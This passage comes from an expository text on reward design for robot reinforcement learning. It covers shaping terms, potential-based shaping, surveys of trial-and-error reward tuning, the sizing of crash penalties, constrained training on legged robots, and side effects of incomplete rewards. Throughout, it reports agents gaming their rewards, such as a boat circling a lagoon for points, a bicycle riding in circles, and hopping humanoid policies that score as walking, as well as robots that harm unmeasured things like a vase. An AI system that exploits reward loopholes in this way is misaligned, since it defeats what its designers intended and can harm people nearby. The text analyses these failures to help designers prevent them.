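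Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* when they moved from balancing to riding towards a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they rewarded the simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the goal is far away, each lap takes the bicycle 40 to 100 metres towards it, which is rewarded, and the same distance back, which is not punished.

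A reward for balancing could also lead to circling. According to a 2024 lecture at Brown University, if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the accumulated reward for staying upright may exceed the reward for arriving.

The best-known later example is a boat-racing video game described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The score depends on hitting targets along the course. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. The targets had the same role as a guidance term, since they were supposed to lie on the way to the finish.

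Guidance terms can also fail in ways other than circling. Popov and colleagues list three faults that surprised them while writing the stages of the brick reward. In one, the arm learned a grasp that was no use for stacking. In another, it held on to the brick, because otherwise it would have lost the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. In the third, the arm flipped the brick, because the formula calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on it. Their final formula treats a brick as grasped when it is at least 3 cm above the table, on the grounds that this is only possible if the arm is holding it. Flipping the brick presumably raised the wrongly chosen point high enough to count as a grasp.

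The arm that kept holding the brick may not have been following the best policy. With the published weights, holding the brick for a whole attempt earns at most 37.5 from the grasping term, whereas policies that stacked reliably earned over 100. The weights may have been different when the fault appeared. But until an arm has completed a stack, letting go only loses it the grasping reward. So a guidance term can mislead training even when the intended behaviour has the higher return.

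### A guidance term that leaves the best policy alone

The remedy for circling is to charge as much for going back as the reward pays for going forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this idea its general form. The designer assigns every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The guidance term for moving from s to s′ is then

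F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount that the return uses.

In the bicycle example, the four places could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 for the goal as well. There is no discounting, so γ = 1. A step forward earns 3 in guidance and a step back loses 3. The loop now earns nothing from guidance and still costs 2 for the two steps, while the direct ride still returns 106. The same holds for a loop of any length when γ = 1. For three states, the guidance adds up to

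(Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + (Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₃)) = 0,

because every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

With a discount below 1, the potentials cancel over the whole run instead of over each loop. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) write out the sum for runs that never end. Each potential after the first again appears twice with opposite signs, so only −Φ(s₀), the negative of the starting state's potential, remains. Because the robot can't influence where it starts, the guidance shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

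Ng and colleagues proved that the same policies are best with or without a guidance term of this kind. They also proved that any other kind of added term can change the best policy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen adds that the theorem also covers policies that are nearly the best, which matters because training rarely finds the best one.

A good potential estimates how much reward is still to come. In one of the test environments, a robot crosses a grid and receives a reward of -1 for each step, and each attempted move works about 80% of the time. The number of steps left is roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a sensible potential is minus that number.

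### What the theorem doesn't cover

The theorem compares a reward with guidance to the same reward without it. If the original reward doesn't account for the vase, the reward with guidance doesn't either. In the gridworld version of the vase problem, potential-based guidance adds the same amount to both routes, so the harmful route still scores two points higher, and the robot may just learn it faster.

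The guarantee also depends on the potential's value where a run ends. Over a run of n steps, the guidance adds up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which varies with the final state. If the potential measures closeness to the goal and the robot falls over just short of it, the robot keeps the credit for its progress, which partly offsets the penalty for falling. Designers can prevent this by setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends, including in failure.

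The theorem does not guarantee faster learning either. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that, for learners that keep an estimate of future reward for each action in each state, potential-based guidance has exactly the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the estimates before learning starts. A misleading potential is therefore like a bad first guess that the learner has to spend time correcting. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning on a humanoid robot was only marginally faster with potential-based terms than with ordinary guidance terms. The potential-based terms tolerated changes of scale much better, so their main benefit there may be that they need less tuning. The paper notes that robotics has mostly used the ordinary kind.

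A designer can also make success more frequent without changing the reward. Popov and colleagues started some attempts partway along a successful run, for example with the brick already in the gripper. When they chose these starting points from anywhere along a successful run, the arm learned the whole task from the success-only reward in the equivalent of less than an hour on 16 robots. This method requires a person or an earlier policy that can already do the task.

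### Write, train, watch, edit

Few designers have a proof that their guidance terms are harmless, so they find out by training. They write a reward, train a policy on it, watch what the robot does and edit the formula, then repeat this until they are satisfied. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) mentions a joking name for the procedure, "graduate student descent". It also gives a formal statement of what the loop is looking for, which in slightly simplified notation is

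R* = argmax over R of E[score(train(R, M))].

Here train(R, M) is the policy that results from training with reward R in environment M, and the score is whatever the designer uses to judge that policy. The formula shows two weaknesses of the loop. The reward it selects depends on the training procedure as well as the task, and anything the score doesn't capture cannot affect the selection.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward within the past year. Half had most recently designed one for a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their reward by trial and error, as had every designer who described the process in an earlier survey of driving rewards. Eighteen judged their rewards by watching how the agent behaved after training, and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only two used the reward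 function to score example runs. Fifteen had started from a reward someone else had written, so one designer's omissions can easily pass to the next.

More recently, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* studied an automated version of the loop, in which a language model proposes the edits. It tested 30 design choices for such systems and found that only four clearly helped. Extra rounds also brought less and less improvement. The paper says this is likely because later rounds mostly adjust the weights of existing terms and seldom change the formula's structure. If human designers do the same, further tuning won't add a measurement that the first draft lacked.

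### Thirty experts and a grid

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for a small simulated task. All had experience of reinforcement learning, and most were doctoral students, though seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour. In the task, an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible not hungry. The participants chose a training algorithm, its settings and a reward of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

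Participants could have used a correct reward function from the start, one that gave 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Any of the algorithms available to them could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added guidance terms.

To check a submitted reward, Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under it and measured how long that policy kept the agent fed. This separates faults in the reward from failures of training. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that did not encode the task, although most of those rewards would have passed a test on the easier layout.

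The second main finding is that people overfitted their rewards, fitting them to one training set-up at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues took each person's rewards and trained agents on them with three standard algorithms. They counted a case as overfitting if an earlier reward clearly beat the submitted one with at least one algorithm. This happened for 15 of 22 participants (68%), counting only those who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked on the easier layout. In the example they describe, the discarded reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per run and the submitted one for about 0.2.

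This is a fairly loose test. The threshold for "clearly" is four extra fed steps per 200-step run, and the test leaves out the algorithm that the participant used. A separate computer experiment gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task with different discounts and compared how the rewards ranked. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the rankings for discounts of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07. With one reward, the agent was fed for about 6 steps per run during training at a discount of 0.99 and about 47 at 0.8. A robot designer who copies a published reward but changes the algorithm or the discount can't assume that it will work as well as it did for its author.

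### Judging each step on its own

Booth and colleagues trace most of the incorrect rewards to participants' habit of ranking the four situations from best to worst and giving each a number to match. In a think-aloud exercise, 83% of participants did this. But a learning algorithm maximises the sum of these numbers over time, so how long the agent can stay in a situation matters as much as how good the situation is.

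One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1.0 for being both. Each number looks reasonable on its own, but the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 per step. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on the smaller grid, and a trip there goes well. The agent arrives without getting thirsty, eats for ten steps and walks back hungry and thirsty, earning roughly 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1.0 − 9 × 1.0 = 3.7. It would have earned 8.4 in the same 28 steps at the water.

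The 0.3 reward for not being thirsty is a guidance term, since not being thirsty is only a means to eating. If the term were potential-based, the agent would receive it once when it drank and lose it when it became thirsty again, so standing at the water would add no further reward.

About 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, but then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

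Judging a reward function from its formula is hard, even for people who didn't write it. Muslimani and colleagues gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the same grid task and asked which of the two better matched an expert's ranking of 12 example runs. With only the formulas and the ranked runs, they picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and 55% of the participants did no better than chance. In another part of the study, the same people also saw a score for each reward, based on how often it put two runs in the same order as the expert did. With the score, they chose correctly 93% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the score is easy to obtain because nobody has to train a policy. It can only reveal faults that show up in the ranked runs.

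### Faults that tuning catches and faults it misses

Some loopholes are easy to notice, such as one that makes a bicycle ride in circles. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in published driving rewards, and they think the designers had probably noticed and removed them during tuning. In the survey by Booth and colleagues, seven of the 24 practitioners had seen an agent exploit a loophole and had edited the reward to close it. But Knox and colleagues warn that subtler loopholes, which limit performance without dominating it, are harder to find by watching the agent.

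Designers can miss rare faults because they watch too few runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy knocks something over once in 1,000 runs and the designer watches 50. The chance of seeing it happen at least once is about 5%. Each edit to the reward function also produces a new policy, so the runs watched before the edit are weak evidence of how the policy that ends up on the robot will behave. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final policy for longer than the ones they tested, which would make its behaviour differ even more from what they have seen.

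Other faults don't show on video. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of its authors watched recordings of simulated robots and rated how fully each had done its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores for tabletop tasks such as pressing a button, but only 0.36 for tasks in which a robot assists a patient and 0.26 for humanoid tasks. The paper attributes the lower correlations to quantities such as contact force and forward speed, which are hard to judge by eye. One policy for scratching a patient's itch scored at least 75% on the benchmark's reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. A designer who tuned that reward by watching the robot might well have accepted it.

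The humanoid benchmark's rewards also had loopholes. Nine of the 67 trained humanoid policies scored above 75%, and the raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped backwards and one that rocked in place. Both scored about as well as the nine trained policies on rewards meant to measure walking and crawling.

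Better video wouldn't help with objects that the simulator doesn't contain, such as the missing vase.

### The case for trial and error

Knox and colleagues accept two uses of this tuning. A designer may tune a guidance term freely, provided it stays separate from the true reward, because guidance is part of the method for solving the problem, not the problem itself. A designer who learns something about the task from watching the robot may also change the reward to match. For example, a designer might not realise that spilling matters until they see a robot carry a full cup at speed, and adding a term for spills then makes the formula more accurate. Knox and colleagues object to changing the definition of the task because another definition is easier for a particular algorithm to learn.

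Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm, to help it learn. The first version is a fixed standard for judging policies trained on the second. This would have been easy in their experiment because the task came with an exact measure of success, but they acknowledge that writing such a measure is hard for many tasks.

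For most robots, designers discover what they want partly by watching the robot and editing its reward function. That is a good reason to keep doing it, and to write down why they made each edit. In a single weighted sum, a penalty added because people dislike being bumped looks the same as one added because training had stalled, so the next person to tune the formula may weaken either without knowing its purpose.

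## Sizing a safety penalty, or using a constraint instead

A penalty can apply to the right harm and still be too small, as with the car that grazed an obstacle to save time. An engineer can check for this before training, using the returns of three imagined runs and a little algebra.

### The break-even point

Suppose a self-driving car earns 10 points per km on a 10 km trip, and a crash subtracts C points and ends the trip. Without discounting, a car that stays parked scores 0, a successful trip scores 100, and a trip that ends in a crash halfway scores 50 − C.

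At C = 10 the crashed trip scores 40, so a certain crash scores higher than staying parked. Any C above 50 corrects that order. Real trips rarely involve a certain crash, but each carries some risk, and C also determines how high that risk can be before staying parked scores higher.

If a share p of trips succeeds and the rest end in a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

G(idle) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

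Knox and colleagues take this equation from utility theory. With the numbers above, 0 = 100p + (1 − p)(50 − C), so p/(1 − p) = (C − 50)/100. That ratio is the number of successful trips for each crash. Each successful trip adds 10 km and the crashed one adds 5 km, so the distance per crash at break-even is

10 × (C − 50)/100 + 5 = C/10 km.

The location of the crash on the route cancels out, so it doesn't affect the result. When parking scores zero, the distance a car must average between crashes for driving to score as well as parking is the crash penalty divided by the reward per km.

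| Crash penalty C | Driving beats parking if crashes are rarer than |
|---|---|
| 10 | one per km |
| 1,000 | one per 100 km |
| 5,000,000 | one per 500,000 km |

If a 10 km trip earns a reward of 100, a crash penalty of 1,000 still makes driving worthwhile as long as the car crashes less than once per 100 km. A designer who tolerates only one crash per 500,000 km needs a penalty of 5,000,000, which is 50,000 times the reward for the trip.

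A penalty for standing still makes the reward more lenient toward unsafe driving. Suppose a car that never leaves its parking space loses 50 points. At C = 1,000, the break-even distance then drops from 100 km to 65 km, because staying parked now scores lower.

The same arithmetic works for walking robots. The ANYmal D reward described earlier gives up to 1.0 per time step for tracking the commanded speed and subtracts 1.0 for each unwanted contact. At 50 time steps a second and a commanded speed of 1 m/s, one time step of contact cancels the reward for walking 2 cm, so the robot breaks even at one knock every 2 cm. The break-even point shows how much harm a robot can do before standing still would score higher. It doesn't predict how often a trained robot will do that harm, which may well be far less, since the robot can usually keep its shins off the stairs without slowing down.

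### What older driving rewards tolerated

Knox and colleagues applied this test to driving research published between 2017 and 2020. The test covers two of the eight checks they propose for reward functions. They examined ten papers closely and could estimate all three returns for nine of them. In seven of those nine, the reward function gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked.

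The table gives five of the nine, with their estimates of each return.

| Task | Parked | Crash halfway | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of the CARLA driving simulator | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| City driving from camera images | 0 | 16,900 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

(For the crowd task, their appendix prints −516 for the crash, which omits the part of the penalty that depends on speed. The figure here includes it, as their break-even result does.)

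Some of the penalties were tiny. The CARLA reward gave 1 point per metre and reportedly subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage, which the car could regain by moving 0.02 mm. The camera-based reward subtracted 100 for hitting a pedestrian, which the car could regain in less than a fifth of a second at 60 km/h. Another reward subtracted the same 50 points for a collision as for running out of time.

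The two rewards that ranked the crash below parking still favoured driving over parking even with frequent crashes. The intersection reward broke even at one crash per 0.11 km, and the crowd reward at about one per km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the crash risk for that age group by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards broke even at a crash rate 2,000 times as high, which implies about one crash per 2,000 km for the teenager.

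One of the seven rewards that ranked the crash higher came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards shouldn't apply to it. Without it, the count is six of eight. Knox and colleagues also had to guess some route lengths and speeds, but most of the gaps are so wide that other reasonable guesses would produce the same ranking. All nine rewards ranked a successful trip above a crash, so a car that learned to drive perfectly would have had no incentive to crash. The weak penalties matter for a car that can't drive perfectly, because they give it too little incentive to slow down or stop.

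### How later rewards treat collisions

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes several ways to penalise collisions by self-driving cars. The simplest subtracts a fixed, hand-set number for any collision, so a slow scrape gets the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Other designs scale the penalty by who or what the car hits, or by the damage, which is easy to read from a simulator but very hard to measure on a road.

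A third option is to scale the collision penalty with speed, as the crowd reward did with 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is in metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 for a crash at 1 m/s and 100,500 for one at 10 m/s. Some rewards also penalise danger before contact, for example when the time to collision falls below a threshold. This is the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining such a term with a collision penalty that depends on severity.

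These designs improve the shape of the penalty but don't determine how large it should be. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a hand-set collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other reward terms. They also repeat a warning from Knox and colleagues about a car stuck behind an obstacle. If the reward subtracts a little for every second without progress, a car that waits long enough loses more reward than it would by ramming the obstacle.

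Some recent driving research takes collisions out of the reward and treats them as a separate cost with a limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) use this approach in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, and point out that in common driving benchmarks the cost appears only on impact. A car approaching a barrier therefore gets no direct warning from the cost.

### When the penalty is too large

Replacing a small penalty with a huge one can stop the robot from learning at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a half-trained car crashes every 2 km. At C = 5,000,000, each km adds 10 points and subtracts 2,500,000 on average. A car that drives this badly scores highest by staying parked, but then it gathers no driving experience, so it never becomes good enough for driving to score higher than parking.

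*Adaptive Reward Penalty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an ICLR blog post, tests a penalty on motor torque in simulation with HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner that researchers often use for testing. The robot ran with hectic steps and tumbled when the penalty weight was 0 or 0.00001, and it applied no torque and stayed where it was when the weight was 10 or 100. The post had to use larger weights than the paper it was reproducing, so a weight that is safe in one implementation may be useless in another.

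Sometimes no fixed weight works well. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained BRUCE, a 70 cm tall humanoid, to walk using less energy. They first tried nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. The low weights didn't save energy, and the high ones made the robot so unstable that it often fell.

Knox and colleagues consider the parked-car problem as an objection to realistic crash penalties and offer two replies. Training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the penalty can start small and grow as the policy improves. In the invented example, with C = 10, a car that crashes every 2 km still earns a net positive reward by driving. Once the car averages 20 km between crashes, the designer can raise C to 100, and so on up to 5,000,000. The reduced penalty is only temporary guidance, and the true reward has the full penalty throughout. Once the penalty reaches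 its true size, the best policy is the one the designer wanted. They don't test this proposal, but some of the constrained methods below do something similar.

### The smallest penalty that guarantees safety

If a penalty can be harmful by being either too small or too large, a designer would like to know the smallest one that is enough to produce a safe policy. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for it. In that paper, a policy is safe if it minimizes the chance of reaching an unsafe state, even if that chance isn't zero.

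In one example, an agent starts one step from an unsafe exit and two steps from a safe one, and every step carries a penalty of 1. If the unsafe exit has no extra penalty, the total penalty is 1 for going there and 2 for going to the safe exit, so the best policy is unsafe. The safe exit becomes better once the total penalty for the unsafe exit is more than 2.

In general, the penalty has to exceed

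(R_max − R_min) × D / K.

R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. D is the highest average number of steps that any policy takes to finish a run. K lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the choice of policy changes the chance of a safe ending. A policy can gain at most R_max − R_min per step by behaving unsafely, over at most D steps. The penalty applies only to the extra share K of runs that end badly, so the penalty times K must exceed this total gain.

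Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a run lasts at most 1,000 steps. If careful behaviour always prevents the harm and careless behaviour always causes it, K is 1 and a penalty just over 1,000 is enough. If careful behaviour lowers the chance of harm by only one percentage point, the penalty has to exceed 100,000. As with the car, the rarer the harm, the larger the penalty has to be.

The paper also claims that with any smaller penalty the best policy is unsafe whatever the task reward, which can't be true in general. If the safe exit is also the nearest one, the best policy uses it even with no penalty. The formula is better read as giving a penalty large enough for every task reward in the given range, though many tasks need a smaller one.

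The guarantee rests on assumptions that are restrictive for robots:

- Reaching an unsafe state ends the run.
- Later rewards count as much as early ones, and every policy worth considering eventually finishes.
- The software can recognise every unsafe state.
- All unsafe states are equally bad.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge the last limitation, noting that breaking a vase is less unsafe than hitting a baby. The first limitation affected their test results. When they let runs continue after the robot hit a hazard, their method still led to fewer hits than the alternatives but struggled to do the task.

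D and K are hard to calculate for a real robot, so they estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest returns that the learner predicts. They tested this on a simple simulated robot that steers around hazards to a goal. A collision ended the run and originally subtracted 1 from the reward. With the estimated penalty, the robot hit hazards far less often than with the original, but earned less reward. The estimated penalty also did better than two constrained methods whose cost limit was zero, so setting the limit to zero doesn't guarantee a safe policy.

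Discounting makes the required penalty depend on how early the robot commits to the harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an unsafe state traps the robot for good and subtracts C at every step. If an unsafe action leads there within H steps, safe actions always score higher when

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, this endless penalty is equivalent to a single penalty of about 11 if the mistake comes 10 steps before the harm, about 173 if it comes 100 steps before, and about 15,000 if it comes 500 steps before. A car that can't brake in time is bound to crash long before the impact, and discounting shrinks the penalty over all that time. The result also assumes that the world is predictable and that every safe state has a safe action available.

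*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, under its assumptions, a large enough finite penalty always does the same job as a strict constraint. Above some threshold, the best policies earn as much reward as any safe policy can. In practice, though, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that learning took longer with larger penalties.

### A limit instead of a weight

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the harm out of the reward. The designer defines a separate cost, such as energy used or the number of collisions, and sets a limit d on its expected total. Training then looks for the policy that solves

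maximise J_reward(π) subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d.

The usual method is to train on the reward minus λ times the cost, where λ, the multiplier, is a penalty weight that the software adjusts by itself. After each round of training, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + β(J_cost − d)).

While the policy's cost exceeds the limit, J_cost − d is positive and the multiplier rises. When the cost is below the limit, the multiplier falls, but never below zero. The step size β sets how fast the multiplier changes.

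With an ordinary reward, the robot BRUCE used about 100 joules per 24-second run, and Huang and colleagues set the limit at 60. Their multiplier starts at 0 with a step size of 0.001. Under the plain rule, it would rise by 0.04 per round for as long as the robot used 100 joules, though they use a refinement that adapts the size of each step. In their tests, step sizes of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 all brought the energy down to about 60 joules, so the method wasn't very sensitive to this setting.

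For the designer, the main advantage of a constraint is that its limit is in physical units. A limit of 60 joules over 24 seconds is an average of 2.5 watts, which an engineer can compare with what a battery can supply. The effect of a penalty weight of 0.03 is unclear until someone has trained a robot with it.

### Constrained training on legged robots

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept only three terms in a walking reward, for following the command, low torque and smooth actions, and replaced the others with eleven constraints. The table shows seven of these constraints for Raibo, the four-legged robot on which they developed the method.

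| What the constraint measures | Limit | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angles out of range | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Joint speeds out of range | 2.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Joint torques out of range | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Contact by anything but the feet | 2.5% | 0.2% | not measured |
| Body too low or too tilted | 2.5% | 0.9% | not measured |
| Foot speed while on the ground | 0.2 m/s | 0.15 m/s | not measured |
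| Foot clearance | at least 7 cm | 11 cm | not measured |

The real-robot figures come from about 25 minutes of walking outdoors. They cover only the three constraints that Raibo's own sensors can check directly, so they show that the policy respected the motors' limits but provide little evidence about what the robot bumped into.

Kim and colleagues add log(d − J_cost), scaled by a constant, to the objective instead of using a multiplier. Here J_cost is the cost and d is its limit. The term is nearly flat while the cost is well below the limit and drops steeply as the cost approaches it. The logarithm is undefined beyond the limit, and an untrained robot breaks most limits. They therefore start by loosening each limit to just above the current cost, then tighten it as the robot improves. This is close to the growing penalty Knox and colleagues suggested.

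They used this design to train seven robots in simulation, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 kg to 135 kg. The only reward weight they had to change between robots was the one for torque. They also changed some limits, but for reasons that are easy to explain. For example, a small robot can't lift its feet as high as a large one. For Atlas, the two-legged robot, they set the permitted hip angles after watching online videos of it walking. Raibo still met every limit when they doubled its torque or smoothness weight.

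However, the method has its own settings. With two of the four alternative settings tested, Raibo's bouncing and rocking ended up at 0.44 and 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

Huang and colleagues tested the energy limit on the real BRUCE, comparing three controllers at about 0.12 m/s over ten runs of ten seconds each. The constrained policy averaged 1.75 watts, a policy trained with an ordinary energy penalty averaged 3.91, and a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot averaged 9.12. The researchers picked runs with similar speeds, and the measurements varied a lot from run to run, but the differences are large. In simulation, the constrained policy withstood pushes about as well as the one with the ordinary penalty.

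Huang and colleagues already had constraints on energy and gait symmetry. When they added constraints on self-collision, foot clearance and foot speed at contact, the robot fell sooner, and none of the three algorithms they tested met the self-collision limit. They suggest that a two-legged robot has fewer ways to move without falling, so imposing many limits at once leaves it few options, and that the software had trouble predicting self-collisions from joint angles. Their final design treats self-collision as an ordinary penalty with a weight of 1.0. Kim and colleagues did train Atlas with all eleven constraints, but only in simulation.

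*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* describes the same difficulty more generally. Multiplier methods usually train a separate predictor for each cost, and training becomes less stable as constraints are added. The paper instead uses the random terminations described earlier, which come from *CaT* (2024), where a real four-legged robot learned to cross a parkour course under such constraints. In simulation, strict versions of the rule without this randomness failed completely, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and never gets far enough to learn anything. An overly strict constraint therefore fails in much the same way as an overly large penalty.

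*Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) sets separate smoothness limits for the upper and lower body of a Unitree G1, and the policy transferred to the real robot on varied ground. The paper still describes constrained training on humanoid hardware as an open challenge.

### What the designer still has to decide

With a constraint, the designer no longer has to search for a weight but still has to find a good limit. Huang and colleagues tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and kept the lowest that still let the robot learn to walk steadily in a reasonable time. Each search took about four hours. The process is still trial and error, though the limits have a physical meaning and the designer can test them in parallel.

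Limits can also be less strict than they look. Kim and colleagues allow contact by parts other than the feet in 2.5% of time steps, because a limit of zero is hard to meet when the policy acts partly at random during training. At 100 time steps per second, that allows two or three steps of contact every second. In simulation, their robots made such contact much less often than the limit allowed.

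A penalty and a constraint also behave differently once the robot is fairly safe. A fixed penalty lowers the reward for every collision, so avoiding one more always raises it. With a constraint enforced by a multiplier, the penalty shrinks once the robot is below the limit, and the policy gains little by improving further. BRUCE's energy use settled at roughly 60 joules in training because that was the limit. This is fine for energy, but if a designer sets the limit at one collision per hour, the robot may keep colliding about that often.

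The limit also applies to the average, so individual runs can far exceed it. Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated cars with a multiplier and a cost limit of 25 per run. In their hardest traffic setting, 39.2% of test runs went over 25 and 31.6% went over 100. They then added a bonus from an image-recognition model that scored how safe each scene looked, which lowered the share of runs over 100 to 19.4%. But part of that gain may have come from driving less, since the share of runs with no cost and almost no reward rose from 5.2% to 28.6%. In the easiest setting, the bonus made the results worse. On a separate racing track, no policy completed the first stage of the route, and lower cost mostly meant less distance travelled. Staying parked satisfies any limit on collisions, so cost is hard to interpret without a measure of progress.

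Very rare harms are difficult for both methods. A limit of one crash per 500,000 km is easy to write down and avoids the awkward penalty of 5,000,000, but with trips of 10 km it means one crash in 50,000 trips. If the software updates the multiplier after every 8,192 trips, a car exactly at the limit will have no crash in about 85% of the batches, and the multiplier will fall after each of them. A batch with a single crash will show a rate six times the limit. The large penalty has a similar problem, since it is absent from most batches and outweighs everything else when it appears.

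For harms tied to a known physical limit, such as a maximum motor torque or joint angle, the evidence favours constraints over penalties, at least on four-legged robots and when there aren't too many constraints. But someone still has to choose what to constrain, and all eleven constraints in the design by Kim and colleagues concern the robot's own movement and its contact with itself or the ground.

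## What is usually left out, and why the robot acts on the gap

Penalties and constraints protect only against outcomes that someone chose to measure. If neither the reward nor any constraint measures an outcome, the best policy under the reward is the same whether that outcome is trivial or disastrous.

### The price of a two-step detour

We can put invented numbers on the earlier example of the robot with the box and the vase. Every step subtracts 1 from the reward. The straight path goes through the vase and takes 10 steps, while the path around it takes 12. Without discounting, the returns are −10 and −12, so the robot goes through the vase. The vase's value doesn't enter into this comparison, so the robot would take the same path however valuable the vase was.

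Now suppose that breaking the vase subtracts C from the total reward, and that a robot on the straight path breaks it with probability q. The straight path then scores −10 − qC on average, so going around scores higher only if the expected penalty, qC, is more than 2.

| Penalty C | Chance of breakage q | Straight path | Path around | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −10 | −12 | Straight |
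| 1.5 | 100% | −11.5 | −12 | Straight |
| 5 | 100% | −15 | −12 | Around |
| 5 | 20% | −11 | −12 | Straight |

The threshold of 2 is the length of the detour, so it changes whenever someone moves the furniture. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a penalty of 5 for breaking a vase on carpet and 10 for breaking one on a hard floor. If the path around took 18 steps, a robot with these penalties would avoid the vase on the hard floor but break the one on the carpet.

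Amodei and colleagues expect a robot's side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less as they want them. A robot that is indifferent to vases doesn't seek them out, but it may break one that stands in its path.

The argument is about the best policy, which training only approximates. If the straight path were better by a thousandth of a point, the difference might be too small to affect training. The robot could then learn either path, and whether the vase survived would be a matter of luck.

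*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives a more everyday example. A self-driving car yields to pedestrians and obeys the traffic rules, but it drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. If the car's objective is to minimise travel time, it has no reason to slow down for the puddles.

### A theorem about incomplete rewards

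Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn the vase argument into a general result. They describe the world by a list of attributes that people value, of which the robot's reward mentions only some. Their main assumptions are:

- People are better off with more of any attribute, and the robot's reward rises with every attribute it mentions.
- All the attributes draw on one limited resource, so that at the limit, more of one means less of another.
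- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The robot keeps optimising until its reward is as high as it can get.

The first proof shows that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute the reward doesn't mention ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were still above that value. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute that the reward does mention, and score higher, so it wouldn't have finished optimising. For a real robot, the shared resource might be time, since moving carefully usually takes longer.

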